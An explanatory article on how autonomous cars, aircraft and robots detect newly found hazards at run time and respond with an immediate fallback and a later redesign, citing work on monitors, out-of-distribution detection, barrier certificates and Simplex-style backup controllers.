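# How autonomous systems respond to newly detected hazards: immediate fallback and later redesign

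## One alarm, two responses

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots carry components that monitor the rest of the machine during operation and raise an alarm when something appears unsafe. An alarm calls for two responses. First, the machine has to protect people at once, usually by slowing down, stopping, or passing control to simpler and more trusted software. Its makers then have to work out what happened, change the design and show that the change works, which can take days or months. The redesign is needed because the immediate response deals with only one machine on one occasion, while every machine of the same design shares the cause of the alarm.

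*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a system that drives a car from a drop-off zone to a parking bay without a human driver. Esen and Liao, engineers at the automotive supplier DENSO, developed it in simulation for FOCETA, an EU-funded project on autonomous systems that contain machine learning. The car finds obstacles with an object detector, which they trained on simulated camera images of people, cars, trucks and other things found in car parks. When they placed an animal in the scene, the detector usually failed to recognise it.

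The detector missed the animal because its training data contained no animals, not because any part of the car had broken. A miss like this also keeps the emergency brake from acting. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes the same project's parking system, in which the brake acts only when the detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. In Esen and Liao's simulation, a separate monitor raised the risk level, and a safety shield (software that can override the driving commands) stopped the car. Stopping the car did not correct the detector, so the next car to meet an animal would miss it too. Esen and Liao therefore propose collecting images with animals in them and retraining the detector.

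Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, carried out both steps on a real car. In a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany, an actor lay down in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying on the ground. A monitor flagged the scene, which triggered an emergency stop and started a recording of the sensor data. After the team retrained the perception model on that recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This was a qualitative test of a single scene, so it shows that retraining on a flagged scene can work, but not how often it would. Without an alarm to trigger the emergency stop, the person's safety in the second run depended on the ordinary driving software, and Aslam and colleagues do not report how that software behaved.

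### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In the parking example, the hazard is that the car keeps driving towards something its detector has not registered, and the animal is the circumstance that triggers it. Before release, designers list the hazards, their causes and the measures against them in a *hazard analysis*. Esen and Liao worried mainly about a collision with a pedestrian, so their safety goal does not mention animals. It requires that, within the intended operating conditions, the car collides with no pedestrian unless the car is already standing still.

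Those operating conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, make up the *operational design domain* for which the makers designed the system. For the parking car, they include one-way driving lanes at least 3 metres wide, no snow or ice, and a top speed of 2.8 metres per second (about 10 km/h). They also include the actors that the car should expect to meet, so an animal may expose a gap in the description of the domain as well as in the training data. In EU law, the European Commission defines automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within an operational design domain.

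A *run-time monitor* observes the system while it operates and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. The *fallback*, a simpler and more trusted behaviour, then takes over. If the trip cannot safely continue, the fallback is meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) is the standard for the manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there. The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body, gives two examples: a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might halt on the spot. In UN documents, the same idea appears as "mitigation risk condition",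 the wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, where the expected end state is a full stop with the parking brake on.

Stopping is about as easy as it gets for the parking car, which has a top speed of 2.8 metres per second. Esen and Liao require braking of at least 7 metres per second squared, so from top speed the car stops within 2.8 / 7 = 0.4 seconds and 2.8² / (2 × 7) = 0.56 metres. These figures exclude the time the car needs to detect the problem.

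The last basic term is the *safety case*, commonly defined as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition. Its top-level claim covers the machine's entire operational life and has two parts, one about operation inside the defined context and one about operation outside it, including unplanned excursions. But all the work it prescribes takes place before deployment, and it leaves safety management in service, when the unexpected animal turns up, out of scope.

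### Three senses of "new hazard"

Engineers may call a hazard new for three different reasons, and the reason decides what they have to redesign.

The clearest case is a hazard that nobody listed, such as the animal in the car park. The redesign team has to add the hazard to the analysis, write a requirement for it and extend the safety goal before it makes sense to ask what the detector needs to learn. Retraining alone would improve the detector, but the safety goal would still cover only pedestrians.

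A team can also list a hazard but misjudge its frequency. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) gives the example of a Boeing 777 that made a series of wild excursions under autopilot near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that feeds motion and air data to the autopilot had restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. Its designers had foreseen a faulty accelerometer, but their restart algorithm assumed at most one, so in effect they had given two simultaneous faults a frequency of zero. A team in this position has to correct the frequency and then review every measure that relied on it. It might write a restart routine that tolerates two faults, or find a way to bypass the unit; Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to a different source of air data.

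A system can also detect a hazard and respond to it badly. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset when their displays went blank. A check inside the display system had detected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible although it was real, and reset the data bus. The check's limit was wrong, but the reset removed the instruments when the pilots most needed them. If only the limit were changed, the system would still blank the displays at the next false alarm. The response itself has to change, perhaps to a warning that marks the reading as doubtful and leaves the displays on.

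A dog could cause the parking car to fail in all three ways. The analysts may never have considered dogs. They may have estimated that a dog would appear once a year, before the operator opened a garage beside a park. Or the car may stop for the dog, then start moving again once the dog is below the camera's view. More pictures of dogs are a good remedy in the first case but do nothing in the last, because the car had already seen the dog.

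### Known and unknown scenarios

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, compare two safety standards for cars. The older one, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic components. ISO 21448 applies to the missed animal because it covers the "safety of the intended functionality", that is, harm from a system that works as built but whose specification or performance falls short.

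Under that standard engineers sort the scenarios inside the operational design domain by whether they know of them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour:

- Area 1: known, not hazardous
- Area 2: known, hazardous
- Area 3: unknown, hazardous
- Area 4: unknown, not hazardous

The aim is to assess and reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Before Esen and Liao's test, the scenario of an animal in the driving lane was in area 3. It moves to area 2 once an engineer has read the monitor's record. This doesn't make anyone safer yet, but the team can now work on the scenario, and a successful fix will move it to area 1. Monitors also detect unusual scenarios from area 4, such as a cat asleep on a wall, which can move directly to area 1.

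"Known" has two meanings here. In ISO 21448, a known scenario is one the analysts know about. When Aslam and colleagues write about converting unknown scenes into known ones, they mean that the scenes have entered the training data. From the day an engineer reads the log until the day a retrained detector reaches the cars, the animal is known in the first sense but not the second. During that time, an operator may have to limit where the cars drive or take them off the road.

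The four areas fit a hazard that nobody listed better than they fit the other two senses of "new". A hazard whose frequency was misjudged, or whose response was poor, already counts as known, so a discovery in the field may leave it in the same area. The team then either revises its estimate of the risk in area 2 or learns that a scenario it had placed in area 1 never belonged there.

### From monitored assumptions to a design loop

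Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, came to run-time monitoring from the problem of certifying aircraft software. In his view traditional methods had become good enough that accidents seldom happened inside the conditions designers had anticipated. He expected software failures to come mainly from violated assumptions: oversights, unforeseen circumstances, or software that stays the same while the world around it changes. His proposal was to write the safety case so that its assumptions stand in the open, in the form

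A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that the requirement R follows from the design S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. For the parking car, R might be that the car hits nothing, and one of the assumptions might be that everything it can meet belongs to a class in the training data. Designers can then build monitors for the assumptions. If one fails, the argument for R no longer covers the situation. The car may be perfectly safe all the same, because this particular trip may not depend on that assumption. Rushby therefore allows a range of responses, from logging the violation and waiting for a clearer sign of trouble to starting a repair or recovery.

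This approach does not work for every assumption, as Rushby concedes. Detecting a faulty component is not always feasible, and he judges that monitoring the assumption directly would not have worked on the 777. For such cases he adds monitors that compare the software's behaviour with its behaviour in testing, and monitors for safety properties of the whole aircraft. A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows why aircraft-level monitors matter. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks. The one that the system had ranked as healthier gave correct commands but could not put them on the data bus, and two engines flamed out although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The root problem was in the requirements, so checking each computer against its low-level requirements would not have revealed it. A monitor can, however, check a rule such as "the pumps run at least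 once an hour". Rushby used these incidents to illustrate the scheme, but did not build or test it.

Fifteen years later, drawing on the FOCETA work, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) listed three responses to a monitor's output in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. The first is to ignore it, for example if a misclassified object makes no difference to the control decision. The second is to take a protective measure, such as switching from an advanced controller to a basic one. The third is to improve the design, for instance by adding the scenario to the training data. Rushby had already noted that logs of anomalies would help engineers find poorly tested cases. Bensalem and colleagues make this feedback from operation to designers routine.

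They join the three uses with "or", which understates the idea, because one flag in the Clausthal test led to both protection and improvement. An alarm that the car can ignore may still be useful to its makers. A misclassification that made no difference this time may matter at another speed or in another lane, and engineers can treat a rising count of them as a warning that an assumption is becoming less reliable. Safety performance indicators (measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case) are based on this idea.

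### How the two responses differ

| | Immediate fallback | Later redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Fractions of a second to seconds | Days to months |
| Information available | Live sensor data and an alarm, often without a cause | Recordings, simulation, events from other machines |
| Who decides | On-board software, sometimes a remote operator | Engineers and managers, in some cases regulators |
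| Machines affected | One | All that share the design |

The fallback can work with less information than the redesign because it only has to choose among a few actions. Rushby points to a NASA system for diagnosing jet engine faults. An engine can fail in many ways, but there are only four things to do about it in flight: nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher. He sees no point in diagnosing a fault in more detail than that choice requires. The parking car can likewise stop without knowing whether the thing in front of it is a dog or a fallen suitcase. The engineers who redesign it do need to know, so that they can decide what to add to the training data.

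It is not always clear who decides on the immediate response. In Aslam and colleagues' architecture, the car passes problems it cannot resolve by itself to a remote control centre. An operator there can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop or drive the vehicle remotely, and hands responsibility back once the issue is over.

A false alarm on board causes one needless stop, but a mistaken redesign goes out to every car, including those that never had a problem. A redesign also puts the evidence for the whole design in doubt. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), another FOCETA paper on the parking system, treats retraining on data from operation as normal practice and warns that recreating the safety case afterwards can take a lot of time and money.

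That expense gives makers a reason to delay the redesign, and a fallback that works well makes delaying easier. If the car stops and nobody gets hurt, nobody outside the company has cause to complain. Aslam and colleagues address part of this problem by having the flag that stops the car also start the recording, but somebody still has to look at the recording.

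## How a monitor can detect a hazard nobody listed

A run-time monitor compares what it measures with a condition that engineers fixed before release. Nobody can write a condition for a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a monitor can detect such a hazard only by its side effects. The hazard may break an assumption behind the design, produce sensor data unlike the training data, or make the machine move in a way that its safety proof rules out. Engineers build a different kind of monitor for each effect, and each kind misses hazards that don't change what it measures.

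### Checking assumptions and constraints

The most direct kind of monitor checks signals inside the machine against written rules and raises an alarm that names the broken rule. These rules can come from a hazard analysis. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to derive rules for a simulated emergency-braking system. STPA treats a machine as a set of control loops and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some context, even if no part has broken.

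The analyst starts from the losses to prevent, such as injury in a collision, and works back to the hazards that could cause them, such as an unsafe distance to the object ahead. The analyst then diagrams the control loops and lists unsafe control actions, such as failing to brake when a collision is imminent. For each unsafe action, the analyst looks for causes in the controller's input data, its algorithm, and the network between controllers. Each cause leads to a constraint on one component, and that constraint becomes a monitor's rule.

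In the simulated car, one controller applies the brakes and sends a status signal to another, which works the throttle. A status of zero means no automatic braking, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for increasingly hard braking. The analysis produced these rules, among others:

- If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released.
- Successive data packets arrive less than a set time apart.
- If the car decelerates harder than a set limit, the status is not zero.

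Gautham and colleagues then injected a fault into the status signal, so that it no longer indicated braking to the throttle controller. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after 4 seconds the gap to the object ahead had shrunk to 1.9 metres, below the required minimum of 2.4. The rule linking deceleration to status exposed the fault well before then. The monitors on the throttle controller and on the network raised no alarm, because the throttle controller was responding correctly to the status it received and the packets arrived on time.

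In a second test, a malicious device on the car's network sent sporadic messages that delayed the distance and speed data going to the braking controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. Later, a monitor at the braking controller also raised an alarm, because the car was not slowing down even though the time to collision had fallen below the time it needed to stop.

That later alarm is more useful for unlisted hazards because its rule, like those of Rushby's aircraft-level monitors, specifies what the whole vehicle must achieve, not what might cause it to fail. The drawback of this broader rule is a later warning. Neither test measured how well the monitors detect unlisted hazards, because Gautham and colleagues took the injected faults from the same analysis that had produced the rules.

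A safety case can also supply the rules. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, go through the claims in a safety case and ask of each one what could happen in service to defeat it. They then choose something to monitor and a trigger. Their example is the object detector of a self-driving car:

| What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|
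| Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| Camera images | Images fall outside the range of the test images |
| Camera calibration | More than 6 months since the last calibration |
| Detection software | An unapproved version is running |
| Lidar | No output reaches the object detector |

The detector in this example had exceeded its safety requirement in testing, so it may still meet the requirement after a 10% rise in misses. The trigger prompts engineers to investigate before the detector falls below the requirement. It also works when nobody knows the cause. If a new kind of winter coat made pedestrians harder to detect, misses would rise even though nobody had listed coats as a hazard.

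When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it usually doesn't register the error, so its misses have to be counted some other way. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the correct answers are often unavailable at run time. Engineers therefore use shifts in the inputs or in the model's predictions as a substitute for measured errors.

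An accurate count can still hide a hazard if it combines all conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary weather and 10% in heavy rain, and one pedestrian in 200 appears in heavy rain. The overall miss rate is 1.045%. If the miss rate in heavy rain doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises only to 1.095%. This relative increase of less than 5% is too small to activate the 10% trigger.

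*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations and estimates the failure probability in each. For example, two values each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations. Each estimate has its own uncertainty, so a situation with little data is marked as poorly known, whereas a single average would have made it look safe. But engineers still choose the dimensions. If the detector often misses people lying on the ground and nobody has made posture a dimension, the misses will be scattered across all eight situations.

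Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method is similarly limited because it covers only challenges that engineers can foresee. They illustrated it with an example and left evaluating it in operation to later work.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Machine-learning components tend to work well on data like their training data and poorly on data far from it. An out-of-distribution detector therefore measures how much the current input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. It needs a sample of normal operation but no list of hazards, so it is an obvious choice for detecting the animal in the car park.

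A common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal data, the network rebuilds similar data accurately but unfamiliar data badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as a novelty score. Engineers choose the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

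One way to compare detectors is to set each one's threshold so that it catches 95% of the anomalies, then measure the share of normal data it flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses this measure for systems that learn to act by trial and error. It gives about 0.95 as the score of an uninformative detector, since a detector that flags at random has to flag 95% of all data to catch 95% of the anomalies. For one of its nine anomaly types, the detector with the better score for ranking anomalies above normal data gave more false alarms at this setting.

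*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) measured how well novelty predicts a collision. The researchers ran Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in simulations of a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection where cars turned and crossed in front of the vehicle. They trained an autoencoder only on messages between Apollo's modules from moments without a collision, and set its threshold to flag 5% of safe frames. It flagged 11.1% of the frames in the last three seconds before a collision on the highway and 23.4% at the intersection.

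These results are worse than they look because the threshold produced more false alarms on the test runs than intended. Judging from the published precision and frame counts, the autoencoder flagged about 7% of safe frames on the highway and about 9% at the intersection. On the highway, it was only slightly more likely to flag a frame before a collision than any other frame.

False alarms also add up over a trip. Apollo's messages arrived 20 times a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means one false flag a second on average. If a single flagged frame counts as an alarm, the autoencoder detected 24 of the 25 highway collisions in the test. Judging by the precision figure, it also raised an alarm in all 50 highway runs that ended safely.

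The autoencoder did badly partly because an unfamiliar scene may be harmless, like the cat asleep on the wall, while a collision can develop among ordinary cars at ordinary speeds. The test shows that a novelty alarm alone would be a poor reason to stop a car in traffic. Cheng and colleagues built the autoencoder as a comparison for their own monitor, and their scenarios contained no strange objects, so the test did not measure how well the autoencoder would detect an animal.

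An input can also look familiar after its correct interpretation has changed. If a city changes the rule for an existing road sign, the sign looks the same to the camera and the novelty score stays low. Naveed and colleagues call this concept drift, as distinct from data drift, in which the inputs themselves change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore treats novelty detection as only one part of run-time monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the context, the flow of data, and the model's delays and outputs.

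A detector can reduce false alarms by looking for a lasting change over many frames. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with the errors of a model that predicts where other road users will go. The correct answers are mostly available in this case, because the car can observe a moment later where those road users went. One large error may be chance, but a run of them suggests that the car has entered a situation the predictor is not suited to.

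This approach has its own trade-off between the delay in detecting a real change and the mean time to a false alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes that stricter control of false alarms often lengthens the delay. A mean time that sounds long can still allow frequent false alarms. At 20 checks a second, one false alarm per 10,000 checks means one about every eight minutes.

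### Testing whether a safety guarantee still holds

Some controllers come with a mathematical guarantee that the machine will probably stay within safe limits. The guarantee depends on how the machine responds to commands and disturbances, so it may fail if a joint wears out or the wind picks up, even when every input looks familiar. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test such a guarantee while the machine is running.

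The guarantee takes the form of a *barrier certificate*. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state x of the machine and satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- From any state in the safe set, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

B works like a danger score that does not rise on average, so a machine starting in state x₀ has a probability of at most B(x₀) of ever leaving the safe set. Every run that leaves the set has a score of at least 1 at that moment. If more than 16% of runs starting from a score of 0.16 left the set, the average score would rise above 0.16, which would violate the last condition.

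One of Cao and colleagues' test systems is simple enough to check by hand. Its state is a single number that should stay between −1 and 1, and it moves according to

xₖ₊₁ = (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · xₖ · (1 − xₖ²)

where ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. The barrier function is B(x) = x². The average square of the bracket with ξ in it is exactly 1, so the expected next score is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². A run that starts at x = 0.4 therefore has at most a 16% chance of leaving the safe range.

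For a complicated robot, engineers may have to train a neural network to serve as B. Training checks the conditions only on sampled states, so the certificate may be wrong from the start. It may also become wrong when the surroundings change. The first two conditions are easy to build in, and the monitor tests the third.

At each step it computes the change in the score, δ, and updates a running total of evidence, M. The evidence starts at M₀ = 1, and after t steps it is

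Mₜ = (1 + λ₀δ₁) · (1 + λ₁δ₂) · … · (1 + λₜ₋₁δₜ)

This is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the danger score will rise. λ sets the size of each bet, and the monitor must choose it before seeing the next change. The evidence grows when the score rises and shrinks when it falls. Capping λ at 1/B(x) keeps the evidence from going below zero.

The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth, M, reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. As long as the certificate is valid, the score does not rise on average, so no betting strategy can make money on average and the expected value of M never exceeds 1. Suppose the gambler stops betting at the alarm and false alarms happen with probability p. The expected value of M is then at least p/α, because M is at least 1/α in runs with an alarm and never negative in the others. Since this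 expected value cannot exceed 1, p cannot exceed α.

The argument holds at whatever step the alarm comes, which is what "anytime-valid" means. The monitor can therefore check after every step and still keep its overall chance of a false alarm within the set limit. If an ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate were repeated at every step, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise well above 5%.

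With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If each step multiplies the evidence by 1.1, it is about 19.2 after 31 steps and 21.1 after 32, so the monitor raises the alarm at step 32.

Detection speed depends on how the monitor bets. The simplest strategy always makes the largest allowed bet, λ = 1/B(x), and M is then the current score divided by the starting score. A run that starts at 0.02 sets off the alarm when its score reaches 0.4. A run that starts at 0.1 would have to reach 2, but it may already have left the safe set at a score of 1. Cao and colleagues instead adapt the bet to recent changes in the score and bet nothing while the recent trend is downwards, so that a quiet period does not reduce the evidence already accumulated.

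The threshold can also vary over a run of planned length. A "patient" threshold starts high and falls to 1/α, which avoids alarms over brief early disturbances and still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. An "impatient" threshold starts low and rises to 1/α, so it catches problems sooner, but the probability of a false alarm may exceed α.

### What the tests of the certificate monitor found

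Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, with the false-alarm limit α set to 5%. On the one-number system, whose certificate is valid, the adaptive monitor with a constant threshold raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting point. On an oscillator with a valid certificate, it raised none. The simplest betting strategy also stayed within the limit, at 4.8%.

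One detection test made the oscillator's certificate invalid by adding a disturbance from step 100 onward. A second test used a neural-network certificate that was trained for another system and turned out to be invalid from the start. The alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit at 82% of the oscillator's starting points and 79% of the other system's. With the simplest betting strategy, these figures were 18% and 24%.

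Those percentages are of starting points, but a machine in service makes one run at a time. With the patient threshold, the monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of individual runs on each of the two systems. It therefore missed the invalid certificate in more than half of the runs, so a single run without an alarm is weak evidence that a guarantee still holds.

An alarm here, like a broken assumption in Rushby's scheme, means that the argument for safety has failed, though the system may still be safe. Nearly half of the oscillator's disturbed runs correctly raised an alarm because the certificate no longer held, but none left the safe set. A run can also leave the safe set without raising an alarm. A valid certificate with a starting score of 0.16 allows up to 16% of runs to leave, so one that does so doesn't necessarily contradict the guarantee.

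In the most realistic test, a neural network controlled a simulated robot arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack while keeping its hand inside a box around the workspace. For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a barrier function on 20 fault-free runs and some constructed unsafe states. They then injected six faults that were not in its training data, with 30 runs for each. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

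| Injected fault | Runs that left the box without the stop | Runs that left the box with the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 20 | 7 |
| **Total, out of 180** | **83** | **19** |

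Together, the monitor and the stop cut the number of runs that left the box by 77%, from 83 to 19. Of the monitor experiments described so far, this one comes closest to detecting a hazard nobody had listed, because one test caught several unrelated faults without a rule for any of them. The faults were fairly crude, though, and all affected how the arm moved. A hazard that didn't change how the arm moved, such as a person reaching into the box, might not affect this barrier function at all.

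Many of the failures occurred because the arm left the box before enough evidence had built up. In several combinations of task and fault, it left in 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds. In a slower case, the wine bottle task with commands rotated by 180°, the alarm came at step 154. Without the stop, the arm left the box at step 206, which was 2.6 seconds after the alarm.

The stop also interrupted runs that would have stayed in the box. No run left the box under the 10-newton push, yet the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of the 30 runs, and completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

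The figure of 19 also depends on a weaker guarantee against false alarms. Cao and colleagues set α to 10% for the arm but used the impatient threshold, which raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 27%. With a constant threshold, which keeps the 10% limit, 40 of the 180 faulty runs left the box, and with the patient threshold, 65 did. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, which is encouraging, but a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still raise no alarms in 30 runs about a fifth of the time.

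Cao and colleagues also used recordings of the faulty arm to correct its commands. After the correction, only one of the 180 runs left the box, and the arm completed 101 tasks, compared with 12 before.

### False alarms over many runs

The limit α applies to each run separately because the monitor resets its evidence to 1 at the start of every run. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day with α at 5% could average up to 50 false alarms a day without violating the guarantee. If each trip had the full 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 trips would be 64%.

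Cao and colleagues suggest dividing a total allowed false-alarm probability among the runs. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 1,000 trips below 5%, each trip gets an α of 0.00005, and the threshold rises from 20 to 20,000. If the evidence grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, the alarm then comes at step 104 instead of step 32. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly developing fault, but the alarm would come too late for the robot arm that left its box within 39 steps.

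An operator of many machines therefore has to accept either false alarms or slower detection on each machine. Rushby's option of logging a weak alarm and waiting for a clearer sign of trouble makes this tradeoff less severe. Counting events across the fleet can also reveal a pattern too weak to see in a single car.

### Predicting a collision without naming its cause

A monitor can also learn the patterns that precede accidents. EvoEye, which Cheng and colleagues compared with the autoencoder, uses the last five frames (a quarter of a second) of output from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. Nobody has to list causes, because the training data only mark whether a collision followed. An unlisted cause can trigger a warning if it produces module outputs similar to those that preceded other collisions.

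With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor flagged 48.9% of the frames in the three seconds before a highway collision and 64.8% at the intersection, far more than the autoencoder did. A simple rule based on time to collision flagged none on the highway and 35.0% at the intersection.

Cheng and colleagues then improved the monitor with six more hours of simulation, aimed at its own mistakes. Their program picks a scenario that it has already run. If the monitor made large or very uneven errors on similar scenarios, the program usually tries a small variation, and otherwise it tends to pick a new scenario at random. It retrains the monitor after every 20 new runs. The share of pre-collision frames that the monitor flagged rose as follows:

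| Training | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Before extra simulation | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Six more hours, random scenarios | 42.6% | 69.5% |
| Six more hours, searching for collisions | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| Six more hours, aimed at the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 75.0% |

On the highway, adding data from random scenarios or from a search for collisions made the monitor miss more dangerous frames, so more data alone did not help. After the targeted runs, the improved monitor caught some of the dangerous frames that the first version had missed, 31.2% of them on the highway and 47.9% at the intersection. The same procedure barely changed the autoencoder, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the monitor must be able to learn from the new runs.

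The monitor gave false alarms in many safe runs when one flagged frame counted as an alarm. Before the extra simulation, it detected all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 intersection collisions. Judging from the precision figures, it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe highway runs and 26 of the 33 safe intersection runs. A stricter threshold, set for 1% false alarms per frame, reduced the false alarms at the intersection to 4 of 33 runs, but the monitor then caught only 64 of the 99 collisions there.

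A much larger share of alarms would be false on real roads, because collisions are far rarer there than in the tests, where a third of the highway runs and three quarters of the intersection runs ended in one. If one trip in 100,000 ended in a collision, and the monitor raised a false alarm on 12% of safe trips, as it did at the intersection with the stricter threshold, operators would get about 12,000 false alarms for each collision. That might be tolerable if an alarm only saved a recording, but it would hardly be tolerable if an alarm stopped the car.

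The search for blind spots varies 20 quantities on the highway, including the positions, speeds and braking of other cars, and 10 at the intersection. It can find dangerous combinations of these quantities that nobody had listed, but it cannot find a hazard that nobody put into the simulator, such as an animal.

The original monitor gave warnings a median of 4.2 seconds before a highway collision and 2.8 seconds before an intersection collision, compared with 1.1 seconds for the time-to-collision rule at the intersection. The highway figure is partly due to alarms raised before the three-second window, on frames the test counts as safe. Whether a few seconds are enough depends on the car's speed and on what the fallback does in that time.

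## Switching to a fallback, and when stopping is dangerous

An alarm protects people only if the machine then changes what it is doing. Software or a person has to choose a response, control has to pass to whatever will carry it out, and the machine has to perform the manoeuvre. Something should then confirm that the result is safe. Each step takes time and depends on parts of the machine that the fault may already have affected.

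*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. In the paper's worked example of such a system, rain is outside the operational design domain, so the system asks the driver to take over when it starts to rain. If the driver doesn't do so within a set time, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane. It also makes this stop if it detects a fault that prevents it from continuing safely.

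The example ends with the car standing still, which is easy to confirm. But a stationary car can be in danger or endanger others, for instance in floodwater, just beyond a bend, or on top of somebody. The check should therefore also cover where the car has stopped and who is near it.

### The range of responses

Stopping is the most drastic of several responses, and each of them relies on something that still has to work:

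| Response | When it helps | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The sensors cannot see as far as usual | Brakes, and drivers behind who react |
| Widen margins | The positions of other road users are uncertain | Detection of those road users |
| Drop a function | One function, such as changing lanes, is unreliable | Everything the remaining functions use |
| Ask a human | The software cannot interpret the scene | A data link or an alert driver, and enough time |
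| Pull over | The trip cannot continue and the lane is busy | Steering, location, and a view of the space around the car |
| Stop in place | The car can no longer steer or see reliably | Brakes |

Even mild responses can affect other parts of the system. *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), an essay from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that enters a cold, foggy valley. The drop in temperature upsets the calibration of the sensor that measures how fast the car is turning, so the software replaces the sensor's reading with an estimate. The estimate is less accurate, and every component that uses it may need different settings. Engineers have to work out these combinations of settings before release because nobody will be checking them while the car is on the road.

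A car can also combine responses. It might slow down while it waits for a human to answer, then pull over if nobody does. This is usually better than waiting at full speed, but it only works if the first response leaves enough time for the next.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can't prove that the software that normally drives an autonomous car will always behave safely, because it is too large and parts of it are machine-learned. They can instead add a much simpler backup controller and focus the proof on that. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this arrangement, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

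The complex controller drives for as long as the simple one could still rescue the machine. A switch checks this repeatedly, and it has to transfer control before a rescue becomes impossible. Suppose the simple controller can do nothing but brake. It can rescue a car that is heading towards a stationary obstacle as long as

d ≥ v·t + v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. The complex controller may do anything it likes while this holds with enough margin to last until the next check. Engineers then need to prove only that the switch and the braking work, however strange the complex controller's behaviour is.

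Aerospace engineers call the same idea run-time assurance. A version for cars is known as doer/checker/fallback. The doer plans a path, the checker tests it against safety rules, and the fallback supplies a safe path if that path fails.

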